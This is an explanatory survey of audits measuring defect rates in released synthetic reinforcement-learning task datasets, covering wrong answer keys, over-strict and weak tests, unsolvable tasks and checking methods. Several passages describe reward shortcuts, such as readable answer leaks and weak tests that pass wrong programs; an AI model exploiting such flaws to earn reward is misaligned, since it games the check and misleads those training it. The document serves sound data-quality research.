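# Measured defect rates in released synthetic reinforcement learning task datasets

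## What a training task contains and how it can be defective

A synthetic reinforcement learning task dataset is a collection of exercises, written at least partly by language models, that another language model trains on by trial and error. The exercises range from competition mathematics to repairing a software library or setting up a server, and a program marks each attempt. Research groups have released several large collections since 2025. Other researchers have checked such collections and found defects such as incorrect answer keys, tests that fail correct work, and exercises that nobody could finish. The share of defective items matters because the model learns from the marks, so faulty marks change what it learns.

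### How a model trains on a task

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such exercises automatically, describes the simplest form of the procedure. At each step the training program draws a question Q, and the model in training produces a group of candidate solutions a₁, …, a_G. A verifier V gives each solution a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely and the rest less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of the method, the update depends only on differences in reward within the group, so a task on which every attempt earns the same reward contributes nothing.

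A task has up to four parts. The statement is the text the model reads. The environment is the files and software the model works on. A math problem needs none, while a coding task needs a whole code repository, usually inside a container (a sealed, reproducible software installation). The verifier is the program or answer comparison that returns the reward. The reference solution is the answer, program or patch (a set of edits to code) that the dataset treats as correct. A rollout is one attempt at the task, including all its steps.

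In coding tasks, the verifier is a set of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the supplied code and must pass once the model has finished, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must continue to pass. A patch earns a reward of 1 only if all the tests pass. The model sees the task statement and the repository but not the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hidden tests are therefore the reward labels. Nothing else in the procedure corrects a test that is wrong.

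### How builders make the tasks

The quality of a mathematics task depends almost entirely on where its stored answer comes from. *SAND-Math* (2025) has a teacher model solve each of 23,437 model-written questions several times. It keeps the 17,578 questions whose solutions all end in the same answer, and that answer becomes the key. *FLAMES* (2025) distinguishes a strict version of this filter, in which all three sampled solutions must match, from a majority version, in which two are enough. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) includes training runs on model-written problems that use the most common answer from a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the target.

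Problems written by people can also have answer keys generated by models. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, collected 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and released them as OpenMathReasoning. They used a model to turn 260,000 proof exercises into questions with a final answer. For these and another 90,000 problems whose forum threads yielded no answer, together about 65% of the dataset, the team used the most common answer among model-generated solutions as the key.

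For programming exercises, tests take the place of an answer key. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 124,006 entries from existing coding datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each entry as a clean problem and wrote about 20 tests for it, based on its understanding of what the program should do. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote one program per problem. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed, then every problem with fewer than five tests left. The resulting dataset, AceCode-87K, has 87,149 problems and 1.38 million tests.

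Repository tasks begin with real software. For SWE-smith, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, took 128 working Python repositories and broke them, in four ways:

- A language model inserted an error into a function, or rewrote the function from its header and description alone (22,060 tasks).
- A script altered the structure of the code, for example by removing a conditional (15,641).
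- A model undid a change that human developers had once made (2,344).
- A script merged several of these bugs into one (10,092).

A candidate bug was kept only if it broke at least one test that had passed before, as about half did. The code before the bug was introduced is the reference solution. A model wrote the task statement from the bug, the output of the test run and the source of one failing test, picked at random. The median task has six failing tests, so the model typically saw the source of only one of the several tests a solution must pass.

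*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built its tasks from repairs instead of bugs, by searching Python repositories for commits, the recorded changes that developers make to code. The code before the commit became the environment, and the commit became the reference solution. If the developers' own tests failed before the commit and passed after it, those tests became the verifier. If no such tests existed, a model that could see the real fix wrote some. A model also wrote the task statements from the commit message, the code change and the test results. It was told not to reveal the solution and, if several tests failed, to concentrate on the most informative one or a subset. This makes the bug reports readable, but a report may leave out something a test requires. R2E-Gym has 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 come from repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench, the standard benchmark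 of real GitHub issues.

Terminal tasks, in which a model works at a command line, need no human-written original. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that draws a value on each of nine axes, such as domain, user persona, programming language and number of commands. Gemini-3-Pro turns the combination into an instruction, source files, a recipe for the container and a test program. Some tests compare output with an expected text. Others apply a numerical threshold, check whether the solution can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, compare the solution with a reference program on random inputs, or send requests to a service that the model was supposed to start. The generator produced 14,601 tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol then labelled their faults and rewrote the tasks it could repair, and the remaining 13,565 were released as TMax-13K.

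Task datasets are thus synthetic to different degrees. SWE-Gym is at the human-made end of the range. Its 2,438 tasks are mined from GitHub, and each pairs an issue with the tests from the change that resolved it.

| Collection | Statement | Environment | Verifier | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | human | human repository | human tests | human fix |
| OpenMathReasoning | human, or a model's rewriting of a human proof exercise | none | comparison with the stored answer | forum answer (190,000) or model vote (350,000) |
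| R2E-Gym | model | human repository | human tests, or model tests where there were none | human fix |
| SWE-smith | model | human repository with an inserted bug | human tests | human code before the bug |
| AceCode-87K | model | none | model tests | a second model's program, for filtering only |
| TMax-13K | model | model | model | expected results from the same model |

Yang and colleagues label SWE-Gym real, R2E-Gym synthetic, and their own dataset, SWE-smith, both. A mined collection can also become partly synthetic when someone repairs it. In Zhang and colleagues' corrected release of SWE-Gym, a model repaired the statements of 184 of the 1,087 tasks. The source of each part of a task determines who is responsible for its defects, so a bad test in SWE-smith is the human developers' error, while a bad statement is the model's.

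### Defects and the rewards they distort

A defective task can reward a wrong attempt (a false positive) or give a correct one zero reward (a false negative).

An invented task shows how each defect produces one or the other. According to the statement, each line of orders.csv lists a customer and an amount, and the task is to write a program that reads a file of this form and prints the customer with the highest total. The file holds four orders: Ana 30, Ben 50, Ana 40 and Cem 20. The correct output is "Ana", whose total is 70. A sound verifier runs the program on orders.csv and on several hidden files of the same form, and checks the printed names against the correct ones.

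| Defect | Meaning | In the invented task | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | the stored answer is incorrect for the task as stated | the reference program picks the largest single order, so the key for orders.csv is "Ben" | a correct program gets 0 (false negative); a program with the same mistake gets 1 (false positive) |
| Unsolvable task | no attempt can complete the task as written | the verifier runs the program on orders.csv, but the builder left the file out | every attempt gets 0 |
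| Underspecified statement | the statement omits something that the verifier demands and that nobody could infer | the verifier expects "Ana,70" | a program that prints "Ana" gets 0 (false negative) |
| Over-strict tests | the tests reject work that does what the statement asks | one test requires the program to import Python's csv module | a correct program that splits the lines itself gets 0 (false negative) |
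| Weak tests | the tests accept work that does not do what the statement asks | the verifier uses orders.csv and no other file | a program that prints the customer with the most orders also outputs "Ana" and gets 1 (false positive) |
| Answer leak | the expected answer, or the means of computing it, is readable in the statement or environment | the hidden files and their answers sit in a folder that the program can open | a program that looks the names up gets 1 (false positive) |

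An unsolvable task doesn't fit either direction exactly, because there is no correct attempt that could be denied a reward. In the training record, every attempt at it scores zero, so it looks the same as a very hard task.

Underspecified statements and over-strict tests overlap. An auditor could file the csv fault under either name, and the builder could fix it by deleting the test or by adding a sentence to the statement. Zhang and colleagues usually leave the tests alone and add the missing requirement to the statement. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which calls such tests "overspecified", warns that a loosened test may let wrong patches through, so whoever repairs one must check both that it accepts correct patches and that it rejects wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues do not count a missing detail as an error if a competent reader could infer it from the repository, for example from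 an existing naming convention.

Real cases look much like the invented ones. In one SWE-Gym task, a test calls a private method that the issue never mentions, so a fix that solves the problem without that method fails. In another, a patch to the data library pandas passes every test even though it ignores a function argument.

### What the admission checks establish

Builders do check tasks before they release them. The usual checks are cheap and automatic, and each of them establishes something narrower than correctness.

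A majority vote over several samples from a model selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. *SAND-Math* treats unanimity as "a strong proxy for a well-posed question and a verifiable answer". Unanimity is evidence of both, but samples from the same model can repeat the same mistakes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to become the answer key. Filtering for agreement also discards questions that the model answers inconsistently, including sound ones that are hard.

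*X-Coder* (2026) applies the vote to the expected outputs of programming tests and measures how often the result is wrong. It took 500 tasks with known correct outputs from the TACO-verified dataset, kept 20 test cases for each, and had solutions from the model R1-0528 vote on every output. With eight solutions per task, 5.27% of the voted outputs were wrong, and using more solutions lowered the error. This rate doesn't show how many tasks were affected, because the roughly 527 wrong outputs could fall in as few as 27 tasks or as many as all 500. Where the reward requires every test to pass, a single wrong output is enough to deny the reward to a correct program.

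AceCode-87K was filtered by checking that solutions and tests agree. This check establishes that at least one program passes all the remaining tests, so the tests do not contradict one another and the reward is attainable. It does not establish that the program or the tests are correct. If both models misinterpret the problem in the same way, the wrong test survives. If the program has a bug, the filter deletes the tests that expose it and keeps the weaker ones. The averages that Zeng and colleagues give imply that GPT-4o-mini proposed about 2.26 million tests, of which 1.38 million remained. The deleted tests must include many hallucinated ones, which the filter was meant to remove, but agreement alone does not show how many good tests were deleted with them.

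Coding collections rely on the fail-to-pass check, which requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution. Because the check covers only these two programs, it establishes that the reward is attainable and that leaving the code untouched does not earn it, but not that the tests score other programs correctly. They may still reject a correct fix that differs from the reference or accept a wrong patch. The same limit applies in SWE-smith, where the two programs are the damaged code and the code before the damage. For the invented task, the check would compare an empty program with the reference. It would accept five of the six defective versions in the table and reject only the one with the missing file, because the reference fails on that version too.

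*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a check of this sort to new agent tasks that a model built from benchmark tasks. The reference solution had to succeed, and doing nothing had to fail. Over 1,451 build rounds, this execution check rejected 349 candidates. A separate model, which compared the task statement with the verifier, rejected 638 more that had passed the check, 44% of all rounds. Its most frequent finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earns the reward without the intended work. In 323 rounds the verifier did not evaluate the requested outcome, in 255 it imposed an unstated requirement, and in 51 the environment leaked the solution; one round could have several findings. These results show which kinds of fault an execution check cannot catch, but they don't measure the defect rate of a released dataset, because the candidates were drafts, many of them revisions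 of rejected ones, and the reviewer was itself a language model.

Ivison and colleagues did not require a strong model to solve each task first, an expensive step that is common for terminal tasks. They relied instead on their training program, which drops any task whose 32 attempts all earn the same reward. This removes unsolvable tasks, but it keeps tasks with weak tests if some attempts pass and others fail.

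### Counting defects

A defect rate is the number of audited items with a stated fault, divided by the number of items audited. It means little unless the report states what counts as an item, how many were audited and who audited them. For example, the audit of SWE-Gym by Zhang and colleagues counts several kinds of item in one dataset. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion (a single condition that a test checks) in the fail-to-pass tests. The audit counted a suspected fault against a task only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that one of the models had written, run and judged to be a reasonable reading of the task statement. To find the opposite error, tests that accept wrong patches, the auditors collected patches by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that had passed on tasks already cleared of over-strict tests. They counted a patch as wrong if both models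 judged it wrong and a script exposed the fault when run.

| Item counted | Stated fault | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | at least one assertion rejects a correct fix | 1,091 of 2,001 | 55% |
| Flagged assertion, in a sample for human review | both human annotators found that neither statement nor repository settles what it checks | 33 of 45 | 73% |
| Passing patch | the patch is wrong | 484 of 1,854 | 26% |
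| Task with a passing patch | at least one of its passing patches is wrong | 224 of 432 | 52% |
| Zero-reward rollout on tasks with over-strict tests | the patch passes once the auditors remove the flagged assertions | 706 of 3,613 | 20% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same 484 wrong patches. Counting every task that has at least one wrong passing patch doubles the rate. The last row is a lower bound because the auditors could not mechanically remove 104 of the 221 flagged assertions.

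The measured rate of a defect also depends on which tasks are counted. For a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 tasks from the original SWE-Gym. They count 142 of these (28%) as flawed by over-strict tests, compared with 55% in the full audit. The sample came from a pool without poorly specified statements, and they limited the share of tasks that the small model never solves, where over-strict tests are most common. The 28% also excludes tasks that they could repair.

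The choice of auditor can matter as much as either. Claude labelled 705 of the 1,854 passing patches incorrect (38%), and GPT labelled 1,088 incorrect (59%). Both labelled 656 incorrect (35%), and a script confirmed the verdict for 484 of those (26% of all passing patches).

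## Samples checked by hand

Most verdicts in the SWE-Gym audit came from two language models, which often disagreed. Several teams that build synthetic collections have instead had people inspect a random sample. Unlike running the reference solution, manual inspection can establish whether a task makes sense and whether its verifier matches the statement. It is slow, so the samples contain only 50 to 240 items.

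### Wrong expected outputs

The *X-Coder* team drew 150 tasks at random from its fine-tuning corpus, which pairs each of about 200,000 model-written programming problems with a solution for a model to imitate. The same pipeline supplies the tests that give the reward in reinforcement learning. The team asked three yes-or-no questions about each task:

- 135 tasks (90.0%) were well defined.
- 131 (87.3%) had a correct reference solution.
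- 131 (87.3%) had correct expected outputs in their tests.

The paper does not report how many tasks had more than one fault, so the number with at least one could be anywhere from 19 (12.7%) to 53 (35.3%).

Of the wrong outputs, 94% had the same cause. Some problems ask for a function with a given name and arguments but do not say what a complete program should read or print, and the tests for these problems had empty expected outputs. The majority vote may have caused this. A candidate program that defines the function but never calls it prints nothing, so if eight candidates all do this, the empty output wins by eight votes to none.

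The later checks would also miss the error. The pipeline chooses as reference solution the candidate that does best on one half of the tests and confirms the choice on the other half, but here every candidate passes every test. It then discards the tasks on which GPT-5 passes no test, about 36.9% of the total, but a GPT-5 program that prints nothing would pass here. Mixing models in the vote does not help, because a function that is never called prints nothing whichever model wrote it. Mixing did help on human-written problems from TACO-verified, where replacing two of four R1-0528 solutions with two from Qwen3-235B raised the share of correct outputs from 89.91% to 92.55%. In reinforcement learning, such a task would give full reward to a program that prints nothing and zero to one that prints the right answer.

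The team then added a rule that rejects tasks with this pattern before they enter the final corpus, so the 12.7% appears to describe the corpus before filtering. The team reports no second audit. If the 94% holds for tasks as well as for individual outputs, the rule removes about 18 of the 19 tasks, leaving about one task in 130 with a wrong output.

The team had also tested its reference solutions on 500 tasks from TACO-verified. The chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the tests, but 15.0% of the solutions failed at least one test. Only the 15.0% is comparable with the 12.7% from the hand audit, because both are percentages of tasks.

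In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) get expected outputs by running existing scientific software, such as the fluid simulator OpenFOAM, rather than by taking a vote. A model sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that reproduces the software's behavior on hidden inputs. The researchers run the software twice to confirm that its outputs repeat, and they reject a task if a program can pass by copying one of the example outputs.

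The collection was rebuilt with one check removed at a time to measure what each check contributes. A task counted as invalid if its stored output was wrong or a shortcut solved it.

| Version | Tasks | Invalid | Solved by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without output comparison | 3,348 | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the copying check | 3,252 | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Final collection | 3,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 8.0% and 9.9% rates are for pools made for the experiment. The second pool has about 322 invalid tasks but only 252 extra tasks, so some of the invalid ones must come from software workflows that the final collection also uses. This is probably because the full pipeline draws new inputs when a check fails, while the weakened one keeps the bad inputs. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. For copying, the audit tried the same three strategies that the pipeline had already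 used to reject tasks. Li and colleagues say the invalid-task counts come from a "quality audit" but don't explain whether people or programs carried it out.

### Statements and grading criteria

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) built about 8,000 tasks for agents that search the web and write answers with citations. An objective task has an answer that outside evidence can confirm, while an open-ended task asks for a report. For an objective task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web, gathers conditions that a valid answer must meet, and arranges them in a tree-shaped rubric. It then turns the rubric into a question, and GPT-5 writes a Python script that scores answers against the rubric. For an open-ended task, a judge model scores the report alongside a reference report, using a weighted rubric.

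Ten annotators inspected 100 objective tasks and five inspected 100 open-ended ones, all from the released fine-tuning set. After practising on shared examples, they agreed more than 95% of the time on every criterion. Inspecting an objective task took more than an hour, and one task could have over 100 rubric items and 2,000 lines of scoring code.

| Tasks | Component | Passed | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
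| Objective | rubric | 99 of 100 | one item had a hard-coded answer |
| Objective | question | 99 of 100 | one question omitted a constraint in the rubric |
| Objective | scoring script | 97 of 100 | one contained the same hard-coded answer; two added constraints absent from the rubric |
| Objective | final answer of the recorded solution | 100 of 100 | none |
| Open-ended | task statement | 98 of 100 | two were underspecified |
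| Open-ended | rubric | 96 of 100 | one missed an aspect of the task, two had partly redundant criteria, one made an unnecessary demand |
| Open-ended | report in the recorded solution | 98 of 100 | one omitted key criteria; one repeated paragraphs |

The five failures among the objective tasks come from at most four tasks, because the hard-coded answer counts as a failure of both the rubric and the script. The question that omits a constraint is underspecified, and the two scripts that add constraints correspond to over-strict tests. Among the open-ended tasks, the last row concerns the solution that a model imitates. According to the other two rows, four to six tasks have a faulty statement or rubric.

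Only a reader who understands the question would notice these faults. A script with an added constraint runs without error and accepts any answer that satisfies it.

An earlier check of the scripts had worse results. Four graduate students compared 50 scripts with their rubrics and found two that did not run and six with rubric errors. Some scripts added criteria that were not in the task. Others checked the wording of an answer but not its truth, or failed to reject answers without cited sources. Xie and colleagues attribute the later improvement to including an objective task in the fine-tuning set only if a teacher model has earned the full score on it.

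Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NexForge*, rated 100 of their own terminal and office tasks from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness of materials, executability, difficulty and absence of leaked solutions. Most tasks scored at least 4 and none scored below 3, but the team does not say which score marks a defect, so the ratings do not yield a defect rate. The tasks have no verifiers and are used only for imitation, so the ratings provide no evidence about rewards.

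### Tasks that nobody can finish

The selection that improved the fine-tuning set of Xie and colleagues also left 864 objective tasks that the teacher never solved, which the team reserved for reinforcement learning. An over-strict script or an impossible question can keep the teacher from ever earning the full score, so such faults are probably more common among these 864 tasks than among those the annotators saw. The team reports no audit of the 864, so its pass rates of 97% to 100% do not apply to the objective tasks used for reinforcement learning.

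Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, looked for unsolvable tasks by trying to carry them out. A language model had generated 500 small websites, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. One task was to order a wireless mouse for under $30. Each page looked plausible, but nobody could have completed the purchase. The product list gave the price as $24.99 and the product page as $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the stored cart, and the route to the cart page was missing. The verifier checked whether the order had the status "placed", which no button could set.

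The team's search program looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies the verifier within a fixed number of steps. It found one for 48.6% of the tasks as first generated and for 94.8% after automatic repair. Because the repair procedure relies on the same search, the team checked the result in two other ways, using 720 tasks across 120 websites. It wrote a second search program, and the authors replayed 240 of the tasks themselves.

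| Test | Raw | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original search finds a solution | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Second search finds a solution | 46.1% | 92.9% |
| Authors can carry out the task | 44.8% | 91.7% |
| False-feasible rate | 12.4% | 2.3% |

A task is false-feasible if the original search passes it but both the second search and the authors reject it. The definition does not specify whether the 12.4% is a share of all audited tasks or only of those that the original search passed, in which case it would be about 6% of all raw tasks. The authors' own replays matter more for a model in training. In those replays, 55.2% of the raw tasks and 8.3% of the repaired ones were unsolvable. The raw rates describe an intermediate pool, and only the repaired rates describe the finished environments. The paper announces no public release of those environments.

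The team also tested its automatic checks by hand inspection. It labelled every defect it could find in 80 raw websites, for a total of 1,286, or about 16 per site. The automatic count averaged 12.4 per site over all 500 websites. Fixed rules, such as tests for broken links, found 39.4% of the labelled defects, and 96.1% of their reports were correct. A single language model found 66.7% of the defects, and 78.4% of its reports were correct. The team's full set of cooperating checkers found 87.2%, and 91.5% of its reports were correct.

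### Wrong work that passes

Weak tests are hard to find by reading because they contain no visible mistake. An auditor reading the weak verifier in the invented customer-orders task sees a correct expected answer, "Ana". To notice the weakness, the auditor must think of a wrong program that also prints "Ana". None of the three questions in the *X-Coder* audit covers this fault, so a task whose tests use only trivial inputs could pass all three.

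Auditors can learn more by comparing the verifier's decisions with their own. Xie and colleagues did this for 110 judgments by their scoring scripts. The scripts and the human annotators agreed on 108 (98.2%), and in the other two cases the scripts accepted a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues do not report how many of the 110 answers were wrong, so we can't calculate how often the scripts accept wrong answers. If 20 were wrong, for example, the scripts accepted 10% of them.

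Li and colleagues fixed the proportions of valid and invalid outputs in advance by choosing one output labeled "valid" and one labeled "invalid" for each of 100 tasks. Two annotators judged all 200 without seeing the labels or the verifier's decisions, and disagreed on eight. After the disputes were settled, the verifier had accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. The remaining errors mostly involved numbers close to the permitted tolerance and different ways of dividing the same 3D surface into facets.

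This tests only the comparison step. The invalid outputs were altered copies of correct ones, for example with the wrong units, and a model in training may make mistakes that are harder to recognize. The annotators also did not examine whether the few examples in a task, 5.2 on average, are enough to infer what the software does on other inputs. The SWE-Gym auditors found weak tests by starting from patches that had passed.

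### Sample size and independence

Even a perfect reader learns only about the tasks in the sample. If x of n tasks are faulty and p = x/n, a standard 95% interval for the rate in the whole collection, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Of the 150 tasks checked from *X-Coder*, 19 were wrong, so p is 0.127. The formula gives 13.6% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points, or 8.3% to 18.9%. In a corpus of 200,000 tasks, about 17,000 to 38,000 would have wrong expected outputs. Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many tasks, or 600. At an hour per task, few teams would attempt that. Samples of about 100 are common; the manual check of the coding collection Scale-SWE, for instance, also covered 100 tasks.

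The same formula gives these intervals for the other audits:

| Sample | Fault | Rate | 95% interval | Source of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scoring scripts for research tasks | rubric error | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% | earlier check, before the final selection |
| 100 objective research tasks | script does not match rubric or task | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | released fine-tuning set |
| 100 open-ended research tasks | faulty rubric | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% | released fine-tuning set |
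| 240 web tasks, raw | authors cannot carry out the task | 55.2% | 48.9% to 61.4% | intermediate pool |
| 240 web tasks, repaired | authors cannot carry out the task | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% | finished set, no release announced |

The intervals for 12% and 3% overlap, so chance could account for part of the improvement that Xie and colleagues attribute to selection. For the web tasks, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report margins of error of 2.4 points (raw) and 1.8 points (repaired), but a random sample of 240 tasks would give about 6 and 3.5 points.

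The intervals account for sampling error but not for bias in the judgments. Each team audited its own collection, chose the criteria and decided the borderline cases. Someone who built the pipeline knows what a vague task statement was intended to mean, and may not notice that a newcomer could read it differently. Builders also have an interest in a low defect rate. Blind judging, as in the review by Li and colleagues, reduces that bias, but it is harder to arrange when reviewers are judging whether a statement is clear.

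In the SWE-Gym audit, reviewers from outside the original team saw only assertions that language models had flagged. They confirmed 73% of these, which measures how often the flags were right. To measure the defect rate by hand, reviewers would have to read a random sample of all tasks, including those that the models had passed.

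## Math problems and programming exercises solved again

An auditor can also solve the tasks again and compare the results with the stored answers. A model can do this for thousands of problems, so the sample can be far larger than in a manual inspection. But a mismatch may mean that the stored answer is wrong, that the new answer is wrong, that the problem has more than one valid answer, or that the comparison program failed to match equivalent answers.

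### What a mismatch means

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often an answer that doesn't match the key is in fact correct. They needed problems paired with wrong answers for a training experiment, and began with a set that other researchers had assembled. It contained answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that didn't match the keys of DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,300 competition-style problems. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct.

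They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its answer key and listed every valid answer it could find. A symbolic comparison program checked whether the small model's answer was on that list. GPT-5 reviewed the answers the program had not matched, in case they were correct but written unusually. The researchers inspected 100 random verdicts, added the errors they saw to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the inspection on a new sample. The last 100 verdicts they inspected contained no errors. A judge with a 3% error rate would get 100 verdicts right only about one time in twenty, so GPT-5's error rate is probably below 3%.

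GPT-5 Pro found that the answer key left out a valid answer for 9.0% of the set. Zhu and Kang removed these problems and the ones where the comparison had failed, which together made up 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. About one mismatch in six was therefore a false alarm. The true share of false alarms may be higher, because 8 right answers in a sample of 20 give a 95% interval of 22% to 61%.

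The 9.0% covers only the roughly 15,300 problems on which a small, weak model missed the answer key, so it is not a defect rate for all of DeepScaleR. The incomplete keys number about 1,375, or 3.4% of the whole collection, and there could be more among the problems on which the model matched the key. The count also relies on GPT-5 Pro's additional answers. Zhu and Kang accept that some of these may be wrong, since a wrong answer can only make them lose a usable problem, but in an audit of the keys it would add a false defect.

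A formatting error in an answer key can make an automatic comparison reject a correct answer. *ASyMOB* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for symbolic mathematics, gives an example from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. The problem is to express y as a function of x when log₂x − 2log₂y = 2. The full solution correctly ends in y = ½√x, but the stored final answer has an extra comma and reads "½, √x", so the comparison fails. Citing earlier studies, *ASyMOB* puts the rate of labeling and formatting errors in existing math benchmarks at up to 5–10%.

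The difficulty of the problems also affects the mismatch rate. *KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions by OpenAI's o3 model and kept only those whose answers agreed with the key. Of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems written by people, 983 remained, so at most 1.7% were mismatches. The share of wrong keys can be no higher than that unless o3 gave some of the same wrong answers. Of 350 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 304 remained, so up to 13.1% were mismatches. These are more likely to be o3's errors than wrong keys, because AIME's answers come from the competition's organizers.

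Some teams recompute the answers to a whole collection and discard the problems whose answers they can't confirm. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with NuminaMath, which combines human-written problems with several hundred thousand model-written ones. A reward model trained to score mathematical solutions rated the available solutions to each problem. If a solution scored above a threshold, its final answer became the new key. This left 452,000 of 860,000 problems. The discarded 47% are not all defective, since a sound problem is also discarded if it is so hard that no solution scores well.

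### Estimating wrong keys from disagreement

An auditor who knows how often the solver errs can estimate the share of wrong keys without inspecting any problem. Let D be the share of problems on which solver and key disagree, s the share on which the solver is wrong, and k the share with a wrong key. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent and that two wrong answers almost never coincide. Solver and key then agree only when both are right:

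1 − D = (1 − k)(1 − s), so k = 1 − (1 − D)/(1 − s).

If the solver disagrees with 20% of the keys and is wrong 8% of the time, the share of wrong keys is k = 1 − 0.80/0.92, or about 13%. In a set of 1,000 problems, about 130 would have wrong keys. The solver would be wrong on 80 problems, including about 10 of those 130. The other 70 solver errors plus the 130 wrong keys make up the 200 disagreements.

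The estimate depends heavily on s, the solver's error rate. With the same 20% disagreement, an s of 4% implies that 16.7% of keys are wrong, 12% implies 9.1%, and 20% implies none. The auditor must therefore measure s on problems as hard as those in the collection. o3's results on GSM8K and AIME show how much difficulty can matter. False alarms also raise the estimate. If one disagreement in six were spurious, as in the set that Zhu and Kang checked, the real disagreement would be 16.7% and the estimate would fall from 13% to 9.4%.

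Errors shared by the solver and the key do more damage, because the answers match and the wrong key goes unnoticed. Shared errors happen easily when the same model, or a closely related one, produced the key. Every row of the table has 130 wrong keys and 80 solver errors, and only the number of times the solver repeats the key's mistake changes. In the last two rows, all the solver's other errors are on problems with correct keys.

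| Wrong keys that the solver reproduces | Disagreements in 1,000 problems | Estimated wrong keys | Actual wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 13.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 150 | 7.6% | 13% |
| 60 | 90 | 1.1% | 13% |

In the last row, an auditor who checked all 90 disagreements by hand would find 70 wrong keys and miss 60. To detect those, the auditor would also have to check a sample of the problems where the solver and the key agree.

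Using several solvers helps reviewers decide which problems to examine first. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes a way to do this for multiple-choice questions in higher mathematics. The procedure assumes that each model's chance of answering any question correctly equals its overall accuracy, and flags a question when improbably many models get it wrong under that assumption (p < 0.01). For example, if ten models were each right 80% of the time, eight or more would fail the same question by chance only about once in 13,000 questions. The researchers also recorded how much the models' wrong answers agreed, then examined the flagged questions by hand.

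An unusually hard question can also trigger the flag, since no model is equally accurate on every question. The wrong answers help to distinguish hard questions from errors in the answer key. When a question is too hard for the models, their answers tend to be spread across the options. If they all choose the same "wrong" option, the key may be wrong, or the question may have misled them all in the same way.

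### Questions and answers labelled by people

Researchers need items whose faults people have already identified to learn which errors models make and have in common. Two collections of model-written mathematics, both benchmarks for fault detection, provide such items. Five researchers, mostly at Peking University, worked on both.

In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had three models write new math questions based on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some prompts asked for specific kinds of fault. Thirty graduate students solved the questions, decided whether each was sound, and gave a written reason if it was not. Two annotators worked on each question independently, and experts settled their disagreements. The work took two months and cost about $50,000.

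The answers came from three models of very different ability, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. The annotators first checked that the question was sound, then looked for the earliest error in the solution. For example, if a solution sets up the wrong equation and later evaluates 5 + 5 + 2 as 10, only the wrong equation counts.

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second collection, ValiMath, which contains only questions. Five models wrote 10,000 questions based on problems from NuminaMath. Eight experts, selected from about 150 candidates and trained for a month, labelled part of this pool. At least two experts judged each of these questions against five checks and recorded the first one it failed.

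| Collection | Fault | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDebugger, questions | expression | ambiguous, ungrammatical or cluttered wording | 500 |
| | missing conditions | too little information to solve the problem | 500 |
| | contradiction | conditions that cannot all hold | 500 |
| | unrealistic | a solution that makes no sense in practice, such as half a person | 500 |
| MathDebugger, answers | logic | wrong method or wrong equation | 317 |
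| | computation | arithmetic or algebraic slip | 232 |
| | expression | incomplete or unclear answer with sound reasoning | 61 |
| ValiMath, questions | instruction | text such as "please rewrite", or the answer itself, in the question | 143 |
| | language | spelling, grammar or formula formatting | 119 |
| | domain | a single condition that breaks a mathematical rule, such as a negative area | 171 |
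| | contradiction | conditions that conflict with one another | 300 |
| | incompleteness | the conditions do not determine the answer | 115 |

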